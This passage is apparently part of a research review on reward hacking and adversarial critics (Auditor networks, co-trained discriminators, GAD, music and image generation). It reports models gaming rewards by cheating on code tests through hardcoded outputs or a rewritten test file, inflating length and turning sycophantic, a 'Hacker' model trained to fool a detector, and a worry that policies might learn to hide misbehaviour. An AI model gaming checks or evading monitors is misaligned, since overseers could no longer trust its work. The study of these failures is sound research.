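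Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search will miss a bad answer that both reward models overrate. Such errors could be common in their controlled experiment, because the two models were trained on the same comparisons in a different order. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs also made the policy worse, perhaps because the attack's answers were too similar.

### Labels from an auditor

A reward model's internal activations may contain information that is missing from the two scores. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from those activations the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

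The Auditor learns by competing with a second language model, the Hacker. The Hacker trains to get both a high score from a frozen reward model and a high probability from the Auditor. The Auditor trains to separate the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred in the original comparisons. This is close to a GAN, with the Hacker as generator and the Auditor as discriminator, except that some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so labeling them all as exploits could train the Auditor on wrong labels.

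Beigi and colleagues therefore filter the Hacker's answers with the score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

Here $G$ is the Hacker's reward minus the preferred answer's reward, divided by the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer gets 2, the rejected answer gets 1 and the Hacker's answer gets 4, $G$ is 2. $C$ compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is near 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way that the preferred answer does. With $G = 2$, a $C$ of 0.9 gives $S = 0.2$ and a $C$ of 0.1 gives $S = 1.8$, so only the answer with the lower $C$ looks like an exploit.

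In a second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In one test, genuine answers and exploits had almost the same average reward, 0.91 and 0.89, but average Auditor probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. At $\gamma = 2$, those averages give gated rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04. The formula needs rewards above zero, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it, so someone has to choose a zero point for a Bradley-Terry reward.

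The experiments measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its answers were, and how often it cheated on coding tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. They also included Adv-RM and a reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Held-out code tests passed |
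|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced every kind of exploit, but the policy still cheated on almost a third of the coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. They expect it to hold up because the Hacker has already tried hard to fool it. A reward model retrained several times would be a fairer comparison, but the table doesn't include one.

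At the chosen settings, the Auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of answers. Another test gave an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. An AUC that low is inconsistent with those error rates on the same answers, so the Auditor's reliability evidently depends on the test set. It also depends on the kind of exploit. When the Auditor was trained on cheating on code and tested on a different exploit, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

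The Auditor can miss exploits that exaggerate something people preferred, because these move the activations in the expected direction. It can also miss errors in the original comparisons, which supply its examples of good answers. It could also mistake an answer for an exploit if the answer is better than anything in the comparisons in a new way, because such an answer would have a high $G$ and a low $C$. A GAN's discriminator similarly treats any generated image as fake.

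### The argument over what errors cost

Before any of these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether a reward model's errors are dangerous or just take a lot of work to correct. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave for the research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that many plans for making AI safe depend on a helper model, such as a reward model, that training rewards the main model for exploiting. People can correct the helper during training, but Gleave thought the main model might exploit it faster than they can fix it, or learn to produce outputs that fool them too.

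He didn't expect greater ability alone to solve the problem. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, his group had trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games.

In the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that RLHF only needs a reward model that is right, on average, about the current policy's answers, not about every possible answer. Each batch of human labels makes it safe to optimize the policy a little further, and then people label the new answers. Under this view, a reward model that is easy to fool needs more labels, but it doesn't make the final policy unsafe. Greenblatt added that larger models seemed to need fewer labels, so he expected the amount of labeling to fall.

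Gleave partly agreed, but he thought the number of labels could be enormous. Suppose a reward model overrates ten separate features, such as length and flattery. If it generalizes well, ten corrections might be enough. If it needs a correction for every combination of features, the total rises to 1,023, or to more than a million with 20 features. In that case, he said, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human feedback.

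He was more worried about what the policy learns in the meantime. If training rewards bad behavior for a while, it might strengthen some part of the model that works against people's interests, and later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. As a precaution, he suggested that developers train the policy on the current reward model, have people label the results, then return the policy to its last checkpoint and train it again on the corrected reward model. Developers could repeat this until people approved of the results, so the final policy would never have been rewarded for the exploits they found.

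Greenblatt doubted that this would add much safety. He expected a policy that exploits its reward model to be less useful but not dangerous, and he thought companies would notice and fix the problem early. In a later discussion, Gleave accepted that for ordinary RLHF the problem is mostly the cost of labels, since at worst the policy would move from one exploit to another and be useless. He still thought the cost could be very high, especially for tasks that people can't judge well.

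### What the experiments say about it

Results on iterated RLHF mostly support Greenblatt's view on the number of labels. With 4,000 comparisons, small reward models became much harder to overoptimize, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. Adv-RM needed only about 1,000 added pairs per round to stop an attack that had almost always worked. Reward models evidently generalize from one exploit to similar ones.

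But stopping one attack doesn't show how many other exploits remain. Beigi and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because they trained an ordinary policy against the reward model after retraining it. The policy still exploited enough of the reward model's errors to cheat on 32.3% of coding tasks. Greenblatt's argument allows for this, since he would collect more labels at that point, but the result suggests that a single correction can leave much of the problem unsolved.

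Cooper supports Gleave's worry about timing, since its policy broke a frozen reward model in about 120 steps. The version with an updated reward model avoided this by using labels that cost almost nothing. It made ten passes through 10,000 problems, so it could train on up to 100,000 pairs. People would need nearly 1,700 hours to label that many at one minute per comparison. A developer who relies on human labels therefore has to update the reward model less often, optimize the policy more slowly, or both.

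Wolf and colleagues' experiment also supports returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint. Resetting it to the original model worked far better than continuing from an overoptimized policy. New labels didn't repair the continued runs, which doesn't fit Greenblatt's claim that errors only require more labels. However, he had assumed that labels would arrive often, and the rounds in this experiment were long. The damage was also a loss of variety, a much simpler problem than a hidden part of the model that resists correction.

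The Hacker provides the closest evidence for Gleave's deeper worry. When it was trained only on cheating at code, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. Exploiting a reward model can therefore change behavior the exploit didn't involve. However, the Hacker was trained to evade detection, and the experiment didn't test whether correcting the reward would have reversed the change.

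Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, should avoid the problem entirely. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form, and proposed testing this with experiments like those behind the 2022 scaling laws. Later experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues confirmed his suspicion.

None of the four methods used people to label the policy's new answers during training, so the experiments can't show how many human labels a large model would need, or what happens when its exploits fool the labelers as well as the reward model.

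## Training a discriminator alongside a language model

Developers of language models can get labels as easily as in a GAN if they have a collection of answers that they want the model to imitate. A discriminator keeps learning to tell those answers from the model's own, while the model trains to raise the score that the discriminator gives its answers.

### Imitation learning and early text GANs

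*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a discriminator to teach a program a task from recordings of an expert, with no reward and no further data from the expert. The simplest approach, behavioral cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small errors compound because each can take the program into a situation that the recordings don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward from the recordings, but many of its algorithms are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward.

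Ho and Ermon showed that inferring a reward and then optimizing it amounts to matching a distribution, which they called the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

This measures how often the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. If nothing restricts the inferred reward, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. That would be a bad target when there are few recordings, because the policy could never do anything the expert didn't do in them. Ho and Ermon's algorithm therefore penalizes the mismatch more smoothly, using a discriminator trained in alternation with the policy. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin on physics-based control tasks.

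Ordinary language-model training is behavioral cloning with words as the actions. Many researchers suspected that compounding errors made generated text incoherent, and text GANs seemed likely to help because they train on the model's own sentences. SeqGAN (2017) used reinforcement learning to raise a discriminator's score for whole sentences. To evaluate an unfinished sentence, it completed the sentence several times and scored the completions with the discriminator.

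A model that repeated a single good sentence would have received a perfect score in one of SeqGAN's tests. In 2018, Caccia and colleagues measured variety as well as quality. They found that text GANs did worse than models trained the ordinary way, and that most published text-GAN programs were prone to extreme mode collapse. They concluded that compounding errors were less of a problem than the difficulty of training a GAN on text.

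### Generative Adversarial Distillation

In November 2025, Microsoft Research returned to the idea with much stronger starting models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. GAD is meant for teachers whose developers sell access to their text but not their internal probabilities. The usual method in that case is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which is behavioral cloning again.

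The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. Each discriminator started as a copy of its student, with an added layer that outputs a score. Training had two stages:

1. For one pass through the data, the student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
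2. For two more passes, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more probable. The discriminator then updated on the same answers.

The discriminator $D$ minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)\right]$$

where $y_T$ and $y_S$ are the teacher's and the student's answers to prompt $x$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the teacher's answer always preferred. Apart from its sign, it is also the relativistic pairing loss that Huang and colleagues used for R3GAN. An image GAN pairs its images at random, but GAD pairs two answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator can't separate them by topic. When the researchers switched to the classic GAN loss, which scores each answer separately, the smallest Qwen student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9.

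These scores come from GPT-4o, which wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then rated both answers out of 10. The score is the student's share of the combined rating, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7 on test prompts from the same conversations:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
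| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also beat fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning made some students worse. Human judges compared three GAD-trained students with the original and fine-tuned versions of the same models. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

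Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, which model judges tend to rate higher. On the main test, the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD and 319 after fine-tuning, while the teacher's averaged 329. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would have matched its length.

The two models also had to be about equally strong. Without the discriminator's warmup, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.0, slightly lower than with fine-tuning alone. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, although larger discriminators had made the output of some image GANs more varied.

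### Freezing the discriminator

The same project also tested a frozen discriminator. The researchers fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student began reward hacking, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. With a co-trained discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

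This is a direct test of the main difference between GANs and RLHF, because both runs used the same kind of discriminator and the same teacher. But it is only one comparison in one setup, and the evidence of hacking is mostly answer length. The main results also depend on a model judge, and for each experiment the researchers chose the highest-scoring checkpoint whose answers were an acceptable length. If a co-trained student had started to give overly long answers late in training, this rule would have excluded those checkpoints.

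Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made a similar comparison with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, gives the discriminator eight numbers describing each answer rather than the text itself. The numbers cover the answer's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator is a logistic classifier that uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment, half for adults and half for children.

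The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Training against a frozen classifier increased its average answer from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier, answers stayed near 648 tokens.

The classifier's weights show why. For adults, length added $2.57\ell + 2.75\ell^2$ to the log-odds that an answer was a demonstration, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies those odds by more than 10. By the end of the run, a random demonstration outscored a random answer from the policy only 7.6% of the time.

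The researchers then removed length from the features and trained the policies again. These are the win rates against the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone had a win rate of 79.0%, so optimizing against the frozen classifier with all eight features undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Without the length feature, freezing the classifier made almost no difference. Refitting seems to matter most when the critic relies on something the policy can exaggerate. Removing the length feature worked about as well as refitting here, but a developer can only do that after identifying the problem, and a discriminator that takes the text itself as input has no list of features to edit.

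### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's training

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can stop detecting mistakes the student made earlier. Suppose the student often makes up facts, learns to stop, and begins refusing to answer instead. The discriminator now trains on refusals and no made-up facts, so it may stop penalizing made-up facts, and the student can return to them. GANs that move from one kind of image to another without settling have the same problem.

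Researchers working on image GANs and imitation learning had dealt with this by storing old outputs and mixing them into the discriminator's training data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for GAD. Half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps. The student still trained only on its new answers.

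Old answers change what the discriminator learns. Ma and colleagues proved that the best score under GAD's loss is

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the distribution of student answers that the discriminator trains on, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. If the discriminator trains only on new student answers, its optimal score for A is $\log 16$, or about 2.77, higher than for B. If recent versions of the student gave A half the time and the discriminator trains on an even mix of old and new answers, the gap falls to 2.01. The student still learns to prefer A, but the reward depends less on any one version of the student.

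The pool also introduces an error. If the student matches the teacher exactly while the old answers are still evenly split, the mixture contains 65% A and 35% B. A's best score is then still 0.77 higher than B's, so training pushes the student to choose A more often than the teacher's 80%. A short pool limits this error because old answers soon leave it.

Ma and colleagues trained two students, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and used three models as judges. Compared with ordinary GAD, the pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and it helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it.

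In the same experiments, ordinary GAD beat fine-tuning for the Qwen student by 1.9 points according to one judge, but by only 0.1 and 0.5 according to the other two. The gain in the original work was about 1.6 points. The benefit of co-training over fine-tuning therefore depends a good deal on the judge.

Keeping old answers helped more in RARO, a method from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) for learning to reason from expert answers. One language model acts as both policy and critic. As the critic, it receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. A buffer keeps all earlier pairs. On a set of math problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer. Without it, accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning (35.7%).

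### Comparing a student's answers with one another

GAD's discriminator learns to compare the student with the teacher, but GRPO uses its scores to compare the student's answers with one another. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that these goals can conflict. For a given average score across the student's answers to a prompt, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the answers get the same score.

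For example, suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers each score 0. The average loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.13. If the discriminator instead scores the better student answer 1 and the worse one −1, the average loss rises to 0.18, so the discriminator is penalized for telling the two student answers apart.

The student's answers to a prompt can still get different scores, because the features that separate them from the teacher's usually vary among them too. In a full GAD run, though, about 8.5% of prompts had student scores with a spread of less than 15% of the overall spread. In another run, doubling the number of answers per prompt lowered the share of such prompts only from 8.0% to 6.8%. GRPO divides by the spread for each prompt, so when that spread is small, it turns small errors in the scores into large differences in the update. The same problem occurs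 in RLHF when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards.

Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the eight scores for each prompt toward the spacing of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Before the policy update, they also standardized the scores and raised their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A standardized score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, while 1.5 becomes 1.84, so scores far from the mean count for more. The share of prompts whose scores had very little spread fell below 2%. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, all four students improved over GAD on all four test sets, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 48.4 to 50.2 on the main test set.

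The penalty applies even when a student's answers are equally good, so the discriminator may have to produce a ranking that reflects no real difference in quality. That risk should grow as the student approaches the teacher and real differences become harder to find.

### Resemblance as a reward

The formula for the best score implies that a discriminator can't reward the student for improving on the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and the student gives it 5% of the time. Ignoring the constant, that answer scores $\log(0.01/0.05)$, or −1.6. If the teacher gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time and the student gives it 40% of the time, that answer scores +0.4. Training then moves the student from the excellent answer toward the mediocre one, because the score depends only on how often the teacher and student give each answer, not on its quality.

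Once the student matches the teacher, the discriminator no longer ranks the answers. If the teacher makes a certain mistake 5% of the time, so does the student, and the discriminator does not penalize it. GAN training is meant to end this way, but a developer who wants to keep improving the model, or to choose the best of several answers, needs a score that still measures quality.

When Cai and colleagues used a critic that judged answers one at a time, its verdicts became random as the policy approached the expert, and this made training unstable. Having the critic compare pairs of answers, with ties allowed, gave steadier rewards. In practice, the policy stayed far enough from the expert for the critic to remain useful. Using the trained critic to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on the math problems from 41.3% to 53.6%.

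PARED's classifier was less useful for choosing answers. On new prompts, it scored a random demonstration higher than a random answer from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose from 16 of that model's answers, the judge preferred its choice to a random one only 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

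How much a model learns from being rewarded for resembling demonstrations also depends on which features the discriminator uses. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in short programs, using human fixes as demonstrations. With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. In a story-writing task, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

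RARO did improve accuracy without a program to check answers. On the math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. This may differ from the bug-fixing result because RARO's critic is given the expert's answer to the same question. If the two final answers differ, the policy's is probably wrong, so matching the expert's answer is nearly the same as being correct.

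Imitating good scores can also work better than maximizing them. Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED, which rewards ratings typical of the demonstrations, with using the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly as the reward. PARED had a higher win rate than the direct reward for the fine-tuned Qwen model (85.8% vs. 73.8%) but a lower one for a Gemma model (61.8% vs. 75.9%), so the limit on what imitation can reward sometimes lowers performance.

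Damani and colleagues got around the limit by multiplying the discriminator's score by a correctness check, so that a wrong answer scores zero and a correct one scores higher if it looks human. On the bug-fixing task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The discriminator also reduced cheating in an arithmetic task where the model could rewrite the test file. Training on the check alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating appeared around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because it had made the model's answers easy for the discriminator to recognize. Only 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and if most of them had, the discriminator would have encouraged it.

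A model can also imitate first and drop the discriminator later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, trained models to answer questions about images by fine-tuning them on demonstrations, then training them against a co-trained discriminator, and finally rewarding correct answers. They left out the KL penalty in the middle stage because it would have kept the model close to the fine-tuned version they were trying to correct. Adding the middle stage raised average accuracy by 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last stage can make a model better than its demonstrations, but only on questions whose answers a program can check.

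## Adding a discriminator to a task reward in music and image generation

A discriminator rewards a model for resembling a set of examples, which isn't enough when the model must also perform a task. A fixed reward can measure performance on the task, but the model may exploit it. In character animation, *AMP* (2021) trained simulated characters on a weighted sum of a task reward and a discriminator's score for how much their movements resembled recorded motion. Researchers have since used similar combinations to counter reward hacking in music and image generation.

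### Safe chords in live accompaniment

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The model must choose each chord before it receives the melody note that goes with it. Models trained only to imitate written songs do this badly, because written songs rarely show a musician recovering from a wrong guess. Wu and colleagues therefore continued training with PPO, rewarding the model for chords that fit the melody.

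Several frozen networks measured how well the chords fit the melody, for instance by estimating whether the two came from the same song. Rule-based penalties covered invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row. The model still settled on a few simple chords that fit most melodies. Language models can lose variety in the same way under a fixed reward. A bonus for randomness and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 didn't prevent this, though a stronger KL penalty might have helped more.

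The remedy was a discriminator, trained to tell chord sequences in real songs from the model's own. The full reward for a melody $x$ and chords $y$ became

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{fit}}(x,y) + R_{\text{rules}}(x,y) - \log(1 - D(y))$$

The last term is the original GAN generator's loss with its sign reversed. It is 0 when $D$ is 0, 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $D$ is 0.9. Like the original loss, it is almost flat when $D$ is near 0, so the model can learn little from a discriminator that easily spots the model's chords.

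Wu and colleagues therefore limited the discriminator's training. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trained once every five updates. For the remaining 800, it trained only when the added reward averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until the model was fooling it fairly well. It trained 40 times in the first phase and 27 in the second.

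The discriminator received only the chords. Two chords repeated endlessly can fit a melody but don't look like a real song. Chords copied from a different song would pass the discriminator but clash with the melody, which lowers the reward for fit. When the discriminator also received the melody, harmony and diversity both fell, perhaps because it memorized melody-chord pairs from the training songs.

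### Simulated partners and expert musicians

Harmony here is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. The diversity score is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns in a model's output.

| Model | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar dataset | Diversity, unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
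| PPO without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The gain in diversity is well supported. Across three training runs, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, and the gap was larger when GRPO replaced PPO. The gain in harmony is less certain because it was about as large as the variation between runs.

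In another test, the chord model played with a second model that improvised melodies and adapted to the chords. Adding the discriminator raised harmony from 0.540 to 0.648 and diversity from 5.7 to 12.9. The imitation-only model did slightly better, probably because the melody model kept the music close to written songs. The imitation-only model's advantage in harmony disappeared when people played the melody.

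Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without being told which was which: the imitation-only model, the new model and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. They played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The new model had the highest average rating on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than ReaLchords for adapting quickly and for giving the musicians a sense of control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving the same two chords.

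In these sessions, the new model scored about the same as ReaLchords on harmony (0.467 versus 0.462) but higher on diversity (11.8 versus 9.8). ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without the randomness bonus, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

### The discriminator's weight as a KL penalty

An optimal discriminator's raw output is $\ell(y) = \log(p_{\text{data}}(y)/\pi(y))$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, this is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the data. Adding it to a task reward $r$ with weight $w$ therefore gives

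$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y) + w\,\ell(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - w\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with $w$ in place of $\beta$ and the real data in place of the starting model. Nobody can compute the probability of a song under the data distribution, but a discriminator can estimate the ratio from examples. Real data may also be a better reference than the starting model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that the starting model is usually mediocre, so a penalty for moving away from it limits improvement.

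The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is more lenient than $\ell$. Suppose an exploit never occurs in the data but earns $g$ more task reward than any realistic output. An optimal discriminator gives it a $D$ of 0, so its added reward is 0. If a share $s$ of the policy's outputs is realistic and otherwise matches the data, those outputs get a $D$ of $1/(1+s)$ and an added reward of $w\log(1 + 1/s)$. When every output is realistic, that is $0.69w$, so an exploit worth less than this doesn't pay. For a larger $g$, the two kinds of output earn the same total when

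$$s = \frac{1}{e^{g/w} - 1}$$

At $g = 2$ and $w = 1$, only 16% of the outputs are realistic. Doubling $w$ raises the share to 58%. With $\ell$ as the added reward, the exploit would never increase the total reward, because its penalty would be infinite.

When Wu and colleagues doubled the discriminator's weight, harmony on the test songs fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity didn't improve. When they doubled the reward for fit instead, the results barely changed.

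Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a co-trained discriminator explicitly to estimate a penalty. Their discriminator compares the situations and actions a policy reaches with those of a trusted base policy, not with real data. For a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, their theory suggests a weight of

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and $\rho$ is its correlation there with the true reward. A correlation of 0.6 calls for a weight of $0.8\sigma$, and one of 0.95 for $0.31\sigma$. A developer would have to estimate the correlation from some trusted measure of the true reward.

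In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. With the usual KL penalty on each action, the true reward was −73.4, still slightly below the base policy's, while with the discriminator-based penalty it was −47.6. Small changes to each dose can add up to blood-sugar levels that the base policy never produces, and a penalty on the doses alone does not account for this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

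### How image generators exploit their rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images, on different automatic rewards. A reward that predicts human preference led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Rewards for matching the prompt, including one based on an object detector, led to simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

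Combining rewards helped somewhat. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, the 7-billion-parameter model's realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with the preference reward alone and to 0.52 with the object detector alone, but rose to 0.57 with both. The pictures were still oversaturated, and every reward setting produced duplicated limbs, warped objects and similar defects.

To check whether the rewards penalized such defects, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had them. The preference reward favored the clean image in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, and the best existing reward did so in 68%. A vision-language model with an automatically refined prompt reached 80%. Adding its score to the two combined rewards raised realism from 0.57 to 0.65, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

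### Training the reward model against reference images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* retrains the reward model itself as a discriminator. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that existing reward models gave many good images low scores. They used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, a model of human preferences. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than a set of reference images, they trained PickScore's last layers to rank the references higher. As in the music experiment, they trained the critic only when the generator was doing well against it.

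The final PickScore was nearly the same as with a frozen reward model (22.78 compared with 22.82, up from 21.70 before training), but human experts preferred the new method's images for quality 70.0% of the time. Training on PickScore still made images more attractive but somewhat lower in quality than those from the original Stable Diffusion 3, so retraining hadn't removed all of the reward's bias.

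Mao and colleagues kept a fixed reward that checks whether requested text is legible and added a reward for each image's CLIP similarity to a reference. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and experts preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images 85.3% of the time over those from a model trained on the checker alone. The similarity score is also fixed, so it anchors the model but can't adapt to new exploits.

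They also dropped the task reward and trained a small discriminator on top of DINO, a frozen vision network. Experts preferred these images to the original model's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time. The discriminator improved many things a little, but it raised text accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.69, far below the 0.91 reached with the text checker.

The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so some of the improvement comes from copying that model. But experts preferred the DINO version to ordinary fine-tuning more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics, so the training method probably mattered too.

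Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, ran a closer counterpart to the music experiment. They kept a frozen preference model, HPSv3, and added a co-trained discriminator with 13,000 images from a Gemini model as its examples. These are the results when the generator received the critics' gradients:

| Reward | HPSv3 score | Prompt following (UniGen-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.71 | 51.84 |
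| HPSv3 alone | 12.21 | 58.50 |
| Discriminator alone | 10.82 | 62.17 |
| Both | 12.94 | 60.88 |

Adding the discriminator produced much of the improvement in prompt following that HPSv3 alone had failed to produce, and it also raised the HPSv3 score. The paper calls the result with HPSv3 alone reward hacking, but it is a mild case because prompt following was still better than before training. With scalar rewards instead of gradients, adding the discriminator improved prompt following from 61.27 to 64.27 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 12.56 to 11.75.

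### Written checks for known exploits

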